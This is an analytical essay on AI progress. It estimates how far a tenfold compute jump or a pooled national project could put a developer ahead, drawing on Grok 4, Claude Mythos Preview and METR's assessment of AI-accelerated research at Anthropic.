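Elon Musk described Grok 4 as another tenfold step, with "100 times more training than Grok 2", according to R&D World. This is misleading if he meant total training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, at most 1.4 times as much as for Grok 3. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that the tenfold increase was in reinforcement learning. Grok 3 had used so little compute for reinforcement learning that xAI could multiply that amount by ten without making the whole run much larger.

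The score rose by 8 points in three months, a large gain for a small increase in total compute, but compute was not the only change. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes better infrastructure and algorithms that made training six times as efficient, and many new training problems from fields beyond mathematics and programming. xAI also trained the model to use tools such as a web browser.

If the sixfold efficiency gain came on top of the tenfold increase, effective compute for reinforcement learning grew about sixtyfold. The eight-point gain would then work out to a little over 4 points per tenfold increase, about half what the Llama slope predicts for pretraining. Even 4 may be too high, because some of the gain must have come from the new problems and tools. This is consistent with reinforcement learning improving scores less than pretraining does for the same proportional increase in compute,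 but there are other possible explanations, such as a smaller efficiency gain in practice than xAI announced.

Some of xAI's most impressive results also needed extra compute at the time of use. Grok 4 Heavy was the first model to score 50 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but it explores several lines of thought in parallel, so its score can't be credited to the training run alone.

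GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute, according to Ho and colleagues, and now scores 3 points higher. Epoch AI, which estimates that Grok 4's training run cost $490 million, notes that its figures for the model depend on vague public statements by xAI. But the figures would have to be very wrong to change the comparison. Compute helped xAI catch up with its competitors, but OpenAI's better methods more than made up for using less compute.

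### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that those two months brought about six months' worth of progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use as Opus 4.6, which Todd takes as a sign that it is about five times larger.

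Todd considers four explanations. The first is that the result was a fluke, or that Anthropic was catching up after falling behind its competitors. The second is that Anthropic increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring later progress forward but not sustain the faster pace. The third is that the model learned general skills for long tasks, which make each further improvement easier. The fourth is that AI was already greatly speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd finds the first two most plausible and doubts that AI assistance had raised productivity enough by then. Anthropic credits human research but won't describe the advance publicly.

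The compute explanation fits the size of the jump quite well. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, a fivefold increase would add about 6. However, a model five times larger needs five times the compute only if the developer trains it on the same amount of text. If Anthropic also used five times as much text, the run took 25 times the compute, and the predicted gain is 13 points. Anthropic hasn't published the figure, and a price reflects demand and profit as well as size.

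Anthropic's next releases are also consistent with a one-time increase in size. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, was only one point above the old trend. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did not advance its capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. If research had become much faster across the company, these models should have risen above the trend too, although Anthropic may have finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could help.

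But it isn't certain that there was a jump to explain. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the index combines Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Most of those tests are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version gives more weight to programming and long tasks. Anthropic also found that the slope of its trend had increased by a factor of 1.9 with the bend placed at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 with the bend at Opus 4.6. The estimate changes so much with the choice of one earlier model that it must depend heavily on a single new score.

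Outsiders who converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale got about 161, which Todd had heard was slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend for April 2026 is between 159 and 160, so on the public scale the model was roughly in line with the industry trend. It was far ahead only of Anthropic's own earlier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 162 sixteen days later, and Anthropic's Opus line reached the same level with Claude Opus 5 in late July. If 161 is about right, Anthropic's step put it about two weeks ahead of OpenAI and three and a half months ahead of its own Opus line.

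## Deciding whether the jump changes the pace or only the position

The models Anthropic released after Mythos Preview suggest that the company had gained only a one-off lead. A national project might do better, because its extra chips could also speed up the search for better algorithms. How much they would help depends on what limits that search and how fast the project's computing power grows afterwards.

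### A model in which compute drives research

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker set out a simple model covering both uses of compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their first equation, time horizon depends only on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is the training compute of the final run, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and F is a function that the authors leave open at first. Their second equation gives the rate at which algorithms improve:

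yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. Ten times the experiments bring ten times the improvement if λ is 1, but only 3.2 times if λ is 0.5, because many of them duplicate one another. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage improvement is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β, so the better the algorithms are, the more experiments it takes to improve them by 1 percent.

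Algorithms can improve at a steady percentage rate only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. In logarithms, this means

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If experiment compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, λ/β is log 3 ÷ log 4, or 0.79. Other estimates are close. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker quote 0.95 for OpenAI, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates about 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates 1.07 for a similar ratio, but with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

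If compute for experiments and compute for final training runs grow at the same rate, the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth halves the pace of progress. In one of the paper's forecasts, OpenAI's compute follows the company's own 2025 projection, which slows after about 2028. Models then reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.

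### What the Llama and Qwen models can confirm

The paper argues that F is a power law, which would mean that each 1 percent increase in training compute raises time horizon by a fixed percentage. On a log-log chart, models trained by the same methods should then lie on a straight line, and the lines for different model families should be parallel.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other time horizons from benchmark scores. After they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation across 30 data points. They estimate the slope at 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

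The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the biggest model had too little text for its size. With a correction for this, based on the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the single slope explained 95 percent of the variation. A curve that keeps flattening explained slightly more, at 97 percent. If that curve is right, a tenfold jump in compute helps today's models less than it helped these.

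This is fairly good evidence for the first equation, although it comes from only two families. It isn't evidence for the second, because comparing models with the same algorithms can't show what makes algorithms improve. The second equation rests on the assumption that experiment compute is the bottleneck. The paper's evidence for this is that OpenAI's research compute and time horizons both grew steadily up to 2025, but any other input that grew steadily, including the number of researchers, would fit those trends too. Epoch AI's finding that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute gives the assumption some independent support.

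Time horizon is also a rough measure. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main creators wrote that many people overstate its precision, and that a time horizon of four hours doesn't mean an AI can work alone for four hours.

### What a tenfold jump does in the model

The paper deals with slowdowns, not jumps, but its equations imply two results for a tenfold jump that the authors don't derive.

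Suppose the project enlarges only its final runs. C is then ten times the baseline, E is unchanged, and algorithms improve as they would have anyway. Effective compute is ten times higher, so by the earlier formula the lead in capability is log 10 ÷ (log g + log a) years, where g and a are the yearly growth factors of compute and algorithms. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the lead is 11 months.

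Now suppose the project also increases its experiment compute tenfold. Its algorithms start at the baseline level, improve faster for a while, and settle at 10^(λ/β) times the baseline's efficiency. Adding this to the gain from the larger run gives

lead when experiments grow too = (1 + λ/β) × log 10 ÷ ((1 + λ/β) × log g) = log 10 ÷ log g

If compute grows fourfold a year, the lead is 20 months. If it grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold, as the paper estimates, the lead in capability is 10 months when only the final run grows and 18 months when experiments grow with it. The usual answer of 18 months can therefore be right for capability as well as size, but only in the second case.

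The longer lead doesn't depend on the rate of algorithmic progress. The project has as much compute for both purposes as the baseline would have had 20 months later, so its results should eventually be 20 months ahead as well. This removes a major source of uncertainty, because the shorter lead ranged from 6 to 15 months depending on the estimate of that rate.

Algorithms catch up quickly because most research is recent. When experiment compute grows fourfold a year, the past year accounts for three-quarters of all experiment compute ever used. With ten times the usual amount, the project would match the previous total in 25 days. The table shows how the lead grows when compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold.

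| Months since experiments grew tenfold | Lead if λ = 1 (months) | Lead if λ = 0.5 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 16 | 13 |
| 6 | 18 | 15 |
| 12 | 19 | 17 |
| 24 | 20 | 18 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 |

The model leaves out the time needed to train and release a model with the new algorithms, so a real project would be several months behind these figures.

If λ is 1, the project's algorithms become 15 times as efficient in the first year, 3.5 times in the second and 3.1 times in the third, compared with three times a year in the baseline. By the third year, the project is improving at almost the old rate, but from a higher position.

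Maintaining even the old rate of progress requires more compute every year because ideas keep getting harder to find. If experiment compute jumped tenfold and then stopped growing, the project's algorithms would fall behind the baseline's after about 2.6 years, assuming λ is 1.

### How many more experiments the project could run

A project needs ten times as many chips to make both its final runs and its experiments ten times larger, unless it takes chips from other uses. The five leading companies together had 3.5 times as many chips as OpenAI. If the project had all of those chips and divided them among uses as OpenAI does, its final runs and experiments would both grow 3.5-fold. Its lead would be 11 months, the same as from a tenfold larger final run with no extra experiments.

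The project could lengthen its lead by dividing its compute differently. Suppose OpenAI uses half its compute for customers, 5 percent for final runs and the rest for experiments. A project with 3.5 times the chips could make its final run ten times as large by taking compute from experiments, and still have 2.8 times as much compute for experiments as OpenAI. Its lead would rise to 15 months. If it stopped serving customers and divided all its compute between final runs and experiments in the same ratio as before, both would be seven times OpenAI's and the lead would be 17 months.

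All these figures assume that companies learn nothing from their rivals' experiments, but ideas spread as researchers publish papers and change jobs. If ideas spread instantly, every company would already benefit from the whole industry's experiments. Pooling the same chips would then save some duplicated work but add no experiments, and a tenfold larger final run would be worth only 11 months of progress. A realistic lead from pooling the five companies' chips, while still serving their customers, is therefore between 11 and 15 months.

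Researchers may also be a bottleneck. In an appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model algorithmic progress as depending on both experiment compute and staff, with staff contributing about two-thirds. In their data, OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year. With these assumptions, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

Staff matter more for a sudden jump, because nobody can train ten times as many researchers in a few months. With the appendix's figures and compute growing fourfold a year, ten times the compute for both experiments and the final run gives a lead of 17 months instead of 20. Ten times the compute for the final run alone gives 13 months. If staff grow 2.5-fold a year, which is within the range that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports for leading companies, the leads are 15 and 11 months. A merger would bring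 in the other companies' researchers along with their chips, which would restore some of the lost lead.

It is still unclear whether compute can make up for a shortage of researchers, or the reverse. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two models. Their baseline model implies that compute and research labor are strong substitutes. Their alternative model accounts for the fact that experiments near the scale of the largest models need more compute every year, and it implies that neither input is much use without the other.

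In the alternative model, useful experiments have to grow with the final run, so a project with ten times the compute for both can run only as many useful experiments as before. Its algorithms would improve at the old rate, and its lead would stay at about 11 months rather than lengthen. The model's assumption is probably at least partly true, since many improvements that work at small scale fail in large runs.

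### Growth after the chips are pooled

Both leads last only if the project's computing power keeps growing as fast as the baseline. Leading companies' computing power has grown quickly because the industry makes more chips every year and these companies have taken a larger share of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a year earlier. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about 30 percent of the compute added in 2026.

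The two companies' compute can't keep growing faster than the world's total for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and theirs grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

A project that had taken control of nearly all the country's chips would reach this ceiling immediately. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total supply available to it. Recent growth has been about 3.3-fold a year in the world's total and 2.5-fold in sales of new chips. If the baseline grows faster than the project, it makes up a tenfold gap after

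log 10 ÷ log (baseline growth ÷ project growth)

years. The table gives the results for the central and high baselines.

| Baseline growth per year | Project grows 3.3× a year | Project grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 5.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 4× | 12 years | 4.9 years |

The companies in the baseline buy from the same chipmakers as the pooled project, so none of them could end up with more chips than a project that holds almost all of them. As a company's share approached the whole supply, its growth would slow to the industry's rate too. The table leaves out this limit, so taken at face value it implies that pooling would eventually leave the country with smaller training runs than it would have had otherwise.

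Suppose the project takes all the chips in the United States, 6.6 times as many as OpenAI has, and uses a larger share of them for its final training run to make the jump tenfold. Its training compute then grows 2.5-fold a year. Without the project, OpenAI's training compute would grow fourfold a year until OpenAI and one rival each held half of the country's chips. That would take about two and a half years, during which the gap between the two cases would narrow from tenfold to threefold. Compute would then grow at the same rate in both cases, so the gap would stay threefold, which is a lead of about 15 months at 2.5-fold growth.

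If OpenAI alone would have taken over the whole supply, the gap would narrow to 1.5-fold after four years, a lead of five months. Pooling therefore gains less in the long run if the industry would have become more concentrated anyway. The remaining lead comes from giving the final run a larger share, which a company could also do.

A smaller project would reach the ceiling later. The five companies' chips are about half of the estimated American total, so a project that started with them could almost double its computing power by taking over chips used for cloud services and advertising. That would keep its growth above the industry's for a year or more, but it could do this only once.

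### What would make the gain lasting

In the model, the long-run pace of progress depends on how fast research compute grows. If a government raised annual growth in the chip supply from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold, and final training runs and experiments kept the same shares of compute, progress would be about 30 percent faster for as long as the higher growth continued. Fourfold growth would make it about 50 percent faster.

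To speed up progress permanently, the government would have to make AI spending rise by a larger percentage each year than it does now. If an Apollo-sized budget only kept spending a quarter above the baseline every year, the stock of chips would eventually be a quarter larger than in the baseline and would then grow at the old rate. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, this is a lead of about three months. The largest cloud companies are already raising their spending by 70 percent a year, and Epoch AI notes that this spending now takes up most of their operating profits.

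More money also has to produce more chips. According to StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, a summary of another episode, AI chips already take close to 86 percent of the capacity of N3, an advanced manufacturing process at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Switching production from phone processors to AI chips would therefore add little to the supply. The summary identifies the main limit on new factories through 2030 as the supply of machines that print the finest circuits, which the Dutch company ASML makes. If that is right, a government that wanted a lasting acceleration would have to pay for machines and factories several years in advance.

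Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic about supply, concluding that compute per leading model could keep growing at current rates until about 2030 without reaching fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy. But that would only maintain the existing pace. Evidence from recent sales is inconclusive. Epoch AI sees signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. Its *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

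A government could also remove obstacles to construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a count of at least 20 American data center projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. Approving such projects would add capacity after about two years, which is how long a one-gigawatt data center usually takes to build. Once the backlog was gone, growth would again depend on chips and money.

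The same paper describes a possible feedback loop in which better models earn more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips make better models possible. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but they still rely largely on outside investors to fund their expansion.

A project could easily weaken this loop. In the example with the five companies' chips, using the customers' half for research increases the lead from 11 to 17 months. But the project loses those customers' revenue, which the government has to replace with public money that grows just as fast. A state that expects the race to end within two years might accept this, but it would probably be a mistake for a longer effort.

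Progress could also speed up without more chips if AI took over enough of the research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker exclude this possibility by treating compute as the only bottleneck.

### Telling a jump from a change of pace in data

The simplest statistical test fits a straight line to capability scores before the jump and another to the scores after it:

before: score = a + b × t

after: score = a + J + (b + k) × t

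Time t is in years since the jump, J is the immediate gain, and k is the change in yearly progress. In a pure one-off lead, J is positive and k is zero, while a pure acceleration is the reverse. If a test estimates only J or only k, that estimate will include the effects of both.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a version of this test to the arrival of reasoning models. It compared how well eight kinds of curve fit four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems. One used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The rest included a single straight line, a line whose slope could change at one date, and several curves that get steadily steeper.

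The researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted models that weren't used to fit it. They fitted it to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. This guards against choosing a complicated curve merely because it is flexible enough to fit past data. They also removed observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

The pair of lines fitted best overall on the ECI, time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models showed an immediate jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on that test, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

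The results are less clear about what kind of acceleration this was. On individual measures, several of the steadily steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easy to use because developers can check answers automatically. Companies started using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer at about the same time, so the test can't separate their effects.

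A temporary catch-up can look like a permanent change of pace. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, suggests that time horizons began growing faster because developers were quickly raising reinforcement learning compute toward the level of pretraining. Once it reached that level, the extra growth would end, leaving time horizons less than a year ahead of the older trend. The ECI was still rising at the faster rate in the summer of 2026, almost two years after the first reasoning models, which is evidence against a very short catch-up but not against a longer one.

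A national project would cause the same confusion. If it increased compute for both final runs and experiments tenfold and λ were 1, the ECI would rise by about 23 points in the year after the initial jump, as algorithms caught up, and by about 15 the year after that, compared with the normal 14 points a year. A straight line fitted to those two years would show a clear acceleration, even though growth had almost returned to its normal rate by the second year.

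The project would also release few models to measure. Suppose it releases three a year and each score is typically about two points off the trend line. After one year, the standard error of the slope is about 4 points a year, so an acceleration of 7 points a year, half the normal rate, would be hard to distinguish from chance. After two years, the error falls to about 1.4 points a year, small enough to detect that acceleration. Since the first year or two may still reflect the catch-up, a reliable answer could take three or four years.

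Pooling all the leading American companies into one project would also remove the best comparison, because none would be left outside it to show how progress would have gone otherwise. When reasoning models arrived, companies were still releasing models without reasoning, such as GPT-4.5, which showed how models were improving without it. After pooling, analysts would have to extend the old trend or compare the project with foreign developers, who might be copying its methods or reacting to it.

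The growth of the project's computing power would indicate earlier than test scores whether the pace of progress has changed. If chip deliveries and data center construction are growing no faster than the industry's were before the merger, the model predicts no lasting acceleration, even if the first results are impressive.

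## How the answer changes when AI does part of the research

A one-off lead could turn into a lasting acceleration if AI models did some of the research. More compute would produce a better model, the better model would help researchers find improvements faster, and those improvements would produce a still better model. A government that had jumped ahead once would then keep increasing its lead.

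The argument can fail in several places. A better model might help with coding but not with research as a whole, or faster research might be held up by waiting for experiments. Even if every step works, the effect might be too weak to keep going without more chips.

There is fairly good evidence that more compute produces a better model, with a tenfold increase adding about 9 points on the ECI. The other steps are harder to check, and most of the evidence on them comes from one company, Anthropic.

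### Better models and faster research

The cleanest test of whether better models speed up research is a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

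Random assignment makes it likely that the models caused the difference. But this was only one task, and it suits AI unusually well because anyone can time a script and keep only the changes that help. Researchers deciding which idea deserves a large training run don't get such quick feedback.

Anthropic's engineers also each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that an eightfold rise still implies that researchers' total output more than doubled, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. More code also doesn't prove that research is advancing faster. If a company trains a larger model and that model writes more code, the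 larger training run may explain all of the improvement.

The highest estimates of AI speedup come from staff impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Even a fourfold productivity gain would be a strong claim if it applied to the whole job. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt takes such a gain to mean that AI helps as much as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour they work, including time spent in meetings and thinking. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point with Mythos Preview.

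### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to find out whether AI's help with research makes models improve faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and interviewing about 15 employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staffing and the use of AI, but they did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

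Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could report that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of what follows.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace.

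That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Most of the team concluded, partly from the redacted evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

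The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the assessment, gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The industry-wide figure may be better for a national project, because the baseline is the best model any company would have produced.

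Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The public releases alone looked like a single step up at Mythos Preview followed by ordinary progress, but METR thought the unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a one-time jump.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of faster progress, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This is evidence against a rival explanation in *METR Time Horizons*, an online article that attributed faster progress to a temporary rise in reinforcement learning compute and expected it to end in 2026 or 2027. METR had Anthropic's training compute broken down by domain, so it could probably have seen such a rise.

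METR is much less sure about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try many more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

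Anthropic's estimates of its overall speed-up from AI were close to METR's. In its public August report, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

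### How hard the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Training compute supplies part of the progress, but its growth hasn't sped up, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. At double the pace, effective compute would grow 144-fold in a year. Compute still contributes only fourfold, so algorithms must improve 36-fold, which is 3.3 times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

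Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, so that

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute follows its earlier trend, research labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Researchers would therefore have to be four to nine times as productive for progress to be two to three times as fast.

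Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. After allowing for several months of this effect, Cotra suggests that AI may now be speeding up researchers about tenfold. That is close to the figure from the staff polls, but the agreement means little because the polls are so informal and the calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

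### How much of the credit belongs to research compute

Cotra's calculation would give a much lower number if Anthropic had also run more experiments than its old trend implied. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic probably did. A company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can run many more experiments without enlarging its final training runs any faster.

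Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company gives them K times the research compute, labor accounts for 55 percent of the resulting speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45 percent. Dividing METR's 80 percent in the same proportions attributes 44 percent to AI's help and 36 percent to research compute. Other factors account for the remaining 20 percent.

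This dispute and Cotra's calculation are closely connected through the same formula. The table assumes that software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before. It leaves out both other causes, such as hiring, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| Research compute, compared with its old trend | Researchers' productivity | AI's direct share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 5.3× | 100% |
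| 1.5× | 3.8× | 80% |
| 2× | 3.0× | 66% |
| 2.5× | 2.5× | 55% |

Public data make the bottom row look unlikely. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, after average growth of about fourfold a year since 2023. If total compute stayed on that trend, research could get 2.5 times its usual compute only by taking chips from other uses. Suppose experiments previously took a little under half of the total, as they seem to at OpenAI. Even if Anthropic had stopped serving customers and training final models, experiments could have grown to only a little more than twice their trend level.

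A smaller increase is quite possible. The average growth rate might also hide a recent acceleration, and outsiders don't know how Anthropic divided its compute over the year. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed publishing such figures, along with the share of research that AI performs. A record going back to early 2025 would do much to settle the question.

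Tadepalli's split also assumes that compute doesn't get more expensive as the company uses more of it. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, notes that AI deserves more of the credit if compute does get more expensive. Rising costs seem likely, because a company has to outbid others for extra chips or turn customers away. But Anthropic may have run the extra experiments only because AI could program them, so it would be a mistake to treat them as separate from AI's help.

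### Google's contrary finding

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in Google DeepMind's own work. It also found that AI was automating some components of that work, with humans still involved.

Both findings can be true if the automated components were not holding research back. They don't refute METR's findings about Anthropic, because the two companies may use AI differently. A mix of companies that have sped up and others that haven't would also fit METR's lower estimate for the whole industry.

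Google's position may already be changing. On November 29 its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But an interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, and he gave no rate that could replace the October finding. So AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic, though by a still very uncertain amount, and the case that it has done so across the industry is weaker.

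### What feedback does to a one-time jump

Suppose the speed of progress depends only on how capable the current models are. Better models make research faster, and nothing else matters. Write c(t) for the baseline's capability after t months, and suppose the jump takes the project straight to the level that the baseline would reach after T months. From then on, the project follows the same rule from a higher starting point, so

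project's capability after t months = c(t + T)

The project repeats the baseline's history T months early, so it reaches every later milestone T months sooner, however strong the feedback is. Its lead in capability still grows, because T months of progress add more capability as progress speeds up.

The result changes if progress speeds up because of something that grows over time regardless of the jump, such as the supply of chips. The baseline gets those chips too, so once they double its research speed, it can close the same gap in about half the time.

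The table compares these cases for a jump of 9 ECI points. In every case, the baseline is improving at 14 points a year when the jump happens, and that rate doubles every year. In the first case, better models cause all of the speed-up. In the middle case, better models and growing inputs each contribute half on a logarithmic scale, and in the last case, growing inputs cause all of it.

| Years after the jump | Better models cause the speed-up | Half and half | Growing inputs cause the speed-up |
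|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 points, 6.4 months | 9 points, 6.4 months | 9 points, 6.4 months |
| 1 | 18 points, 6.4 months | 12 points, 4.6 months | 9 points, 3.5 months |
| 2 | 36 points, 6.4 months | 17 points, 3.3 months | 9 points, 1.8 months |

These cases look the same in the baseline, but the project's capability lead is four times as large in one as in another, so the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli matters for a national project. If AI causes most of the acceleration, the left-hand column is closer to the truth. Tadepalli's figures of 44 and 36 percent are closer to the middle column.

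None of the columns is a forecast. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled once, and nobody knows whether it will double every year. The table also assumes that after the jump, the project gets no more research compute than the baseline. A project that kept ten times as much compute for experiments would do better, since it would have an advantage in the growing inputs as well as a better model.

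A lead that stays the same in months can still matter more as time passes. Two models six months apart might have similar uses today, but later the same gap might mean that one needs supervision and the other doesn't. A government concerned with relative power would look at the gap in capability, while one that wants to know how much sooner a particular medicine or weapon will arrive would look at the lead in months.

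### Why the same jump buys fewer months

Faster progress in the baseline also shortens the lead from the start. Redwood Research's figure for a year of AI progress is a 15-fold increase in effective compute, which makes a tenfold jump worth about ten months. If software progress doubles that growth rate, effective compute grows 15 × 15, or 225-fold a year, and

12 × log 10 ÷ log 225 ≈ 5 months

At 1.4 times the pace, which is METR's estimate for all developers, the jump is worth 7 months. At the threefold pace that METR would not rule out, it is worth 3 to 4 months. If Google's October finding were typical of the industry, the jump would still be worth about 10 months.

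The lead in training compute doesn't shrink in this way. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, others still need 20 months to train one ten times as large. The usual answer of 18 months could still be correct for compute but more than three times too high for capability.

Delays also matter more. In the earlier example, a project needs 9.3 months for its merger, trial runs and final run, while compute elsewhere grows fourfold and algorithms improve threefold each year. If AI doubles the overall pace, the lead in capability on the day of the decision falls from 11 months to less than 6. When the final run finishes, 3 months of that lead remain if the project has adopted every new method along the way. If it has kept its original methods, its new model comes out almost 4 months behind the baseline.

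A merger could therefore do serious damage if it interrupted research that AI had already sped up. If AI had doubled the pace of research, a company that lost three months to reorganization would miss what used to be six months of progress.

### When feedback could sustain itself

Progress might not keep accelerating after it has doubled in speed. The strongest version of the feedback argument is that AI research could keep speeding up without any additional chips. Whether that is possible depends on whether AI systems get better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

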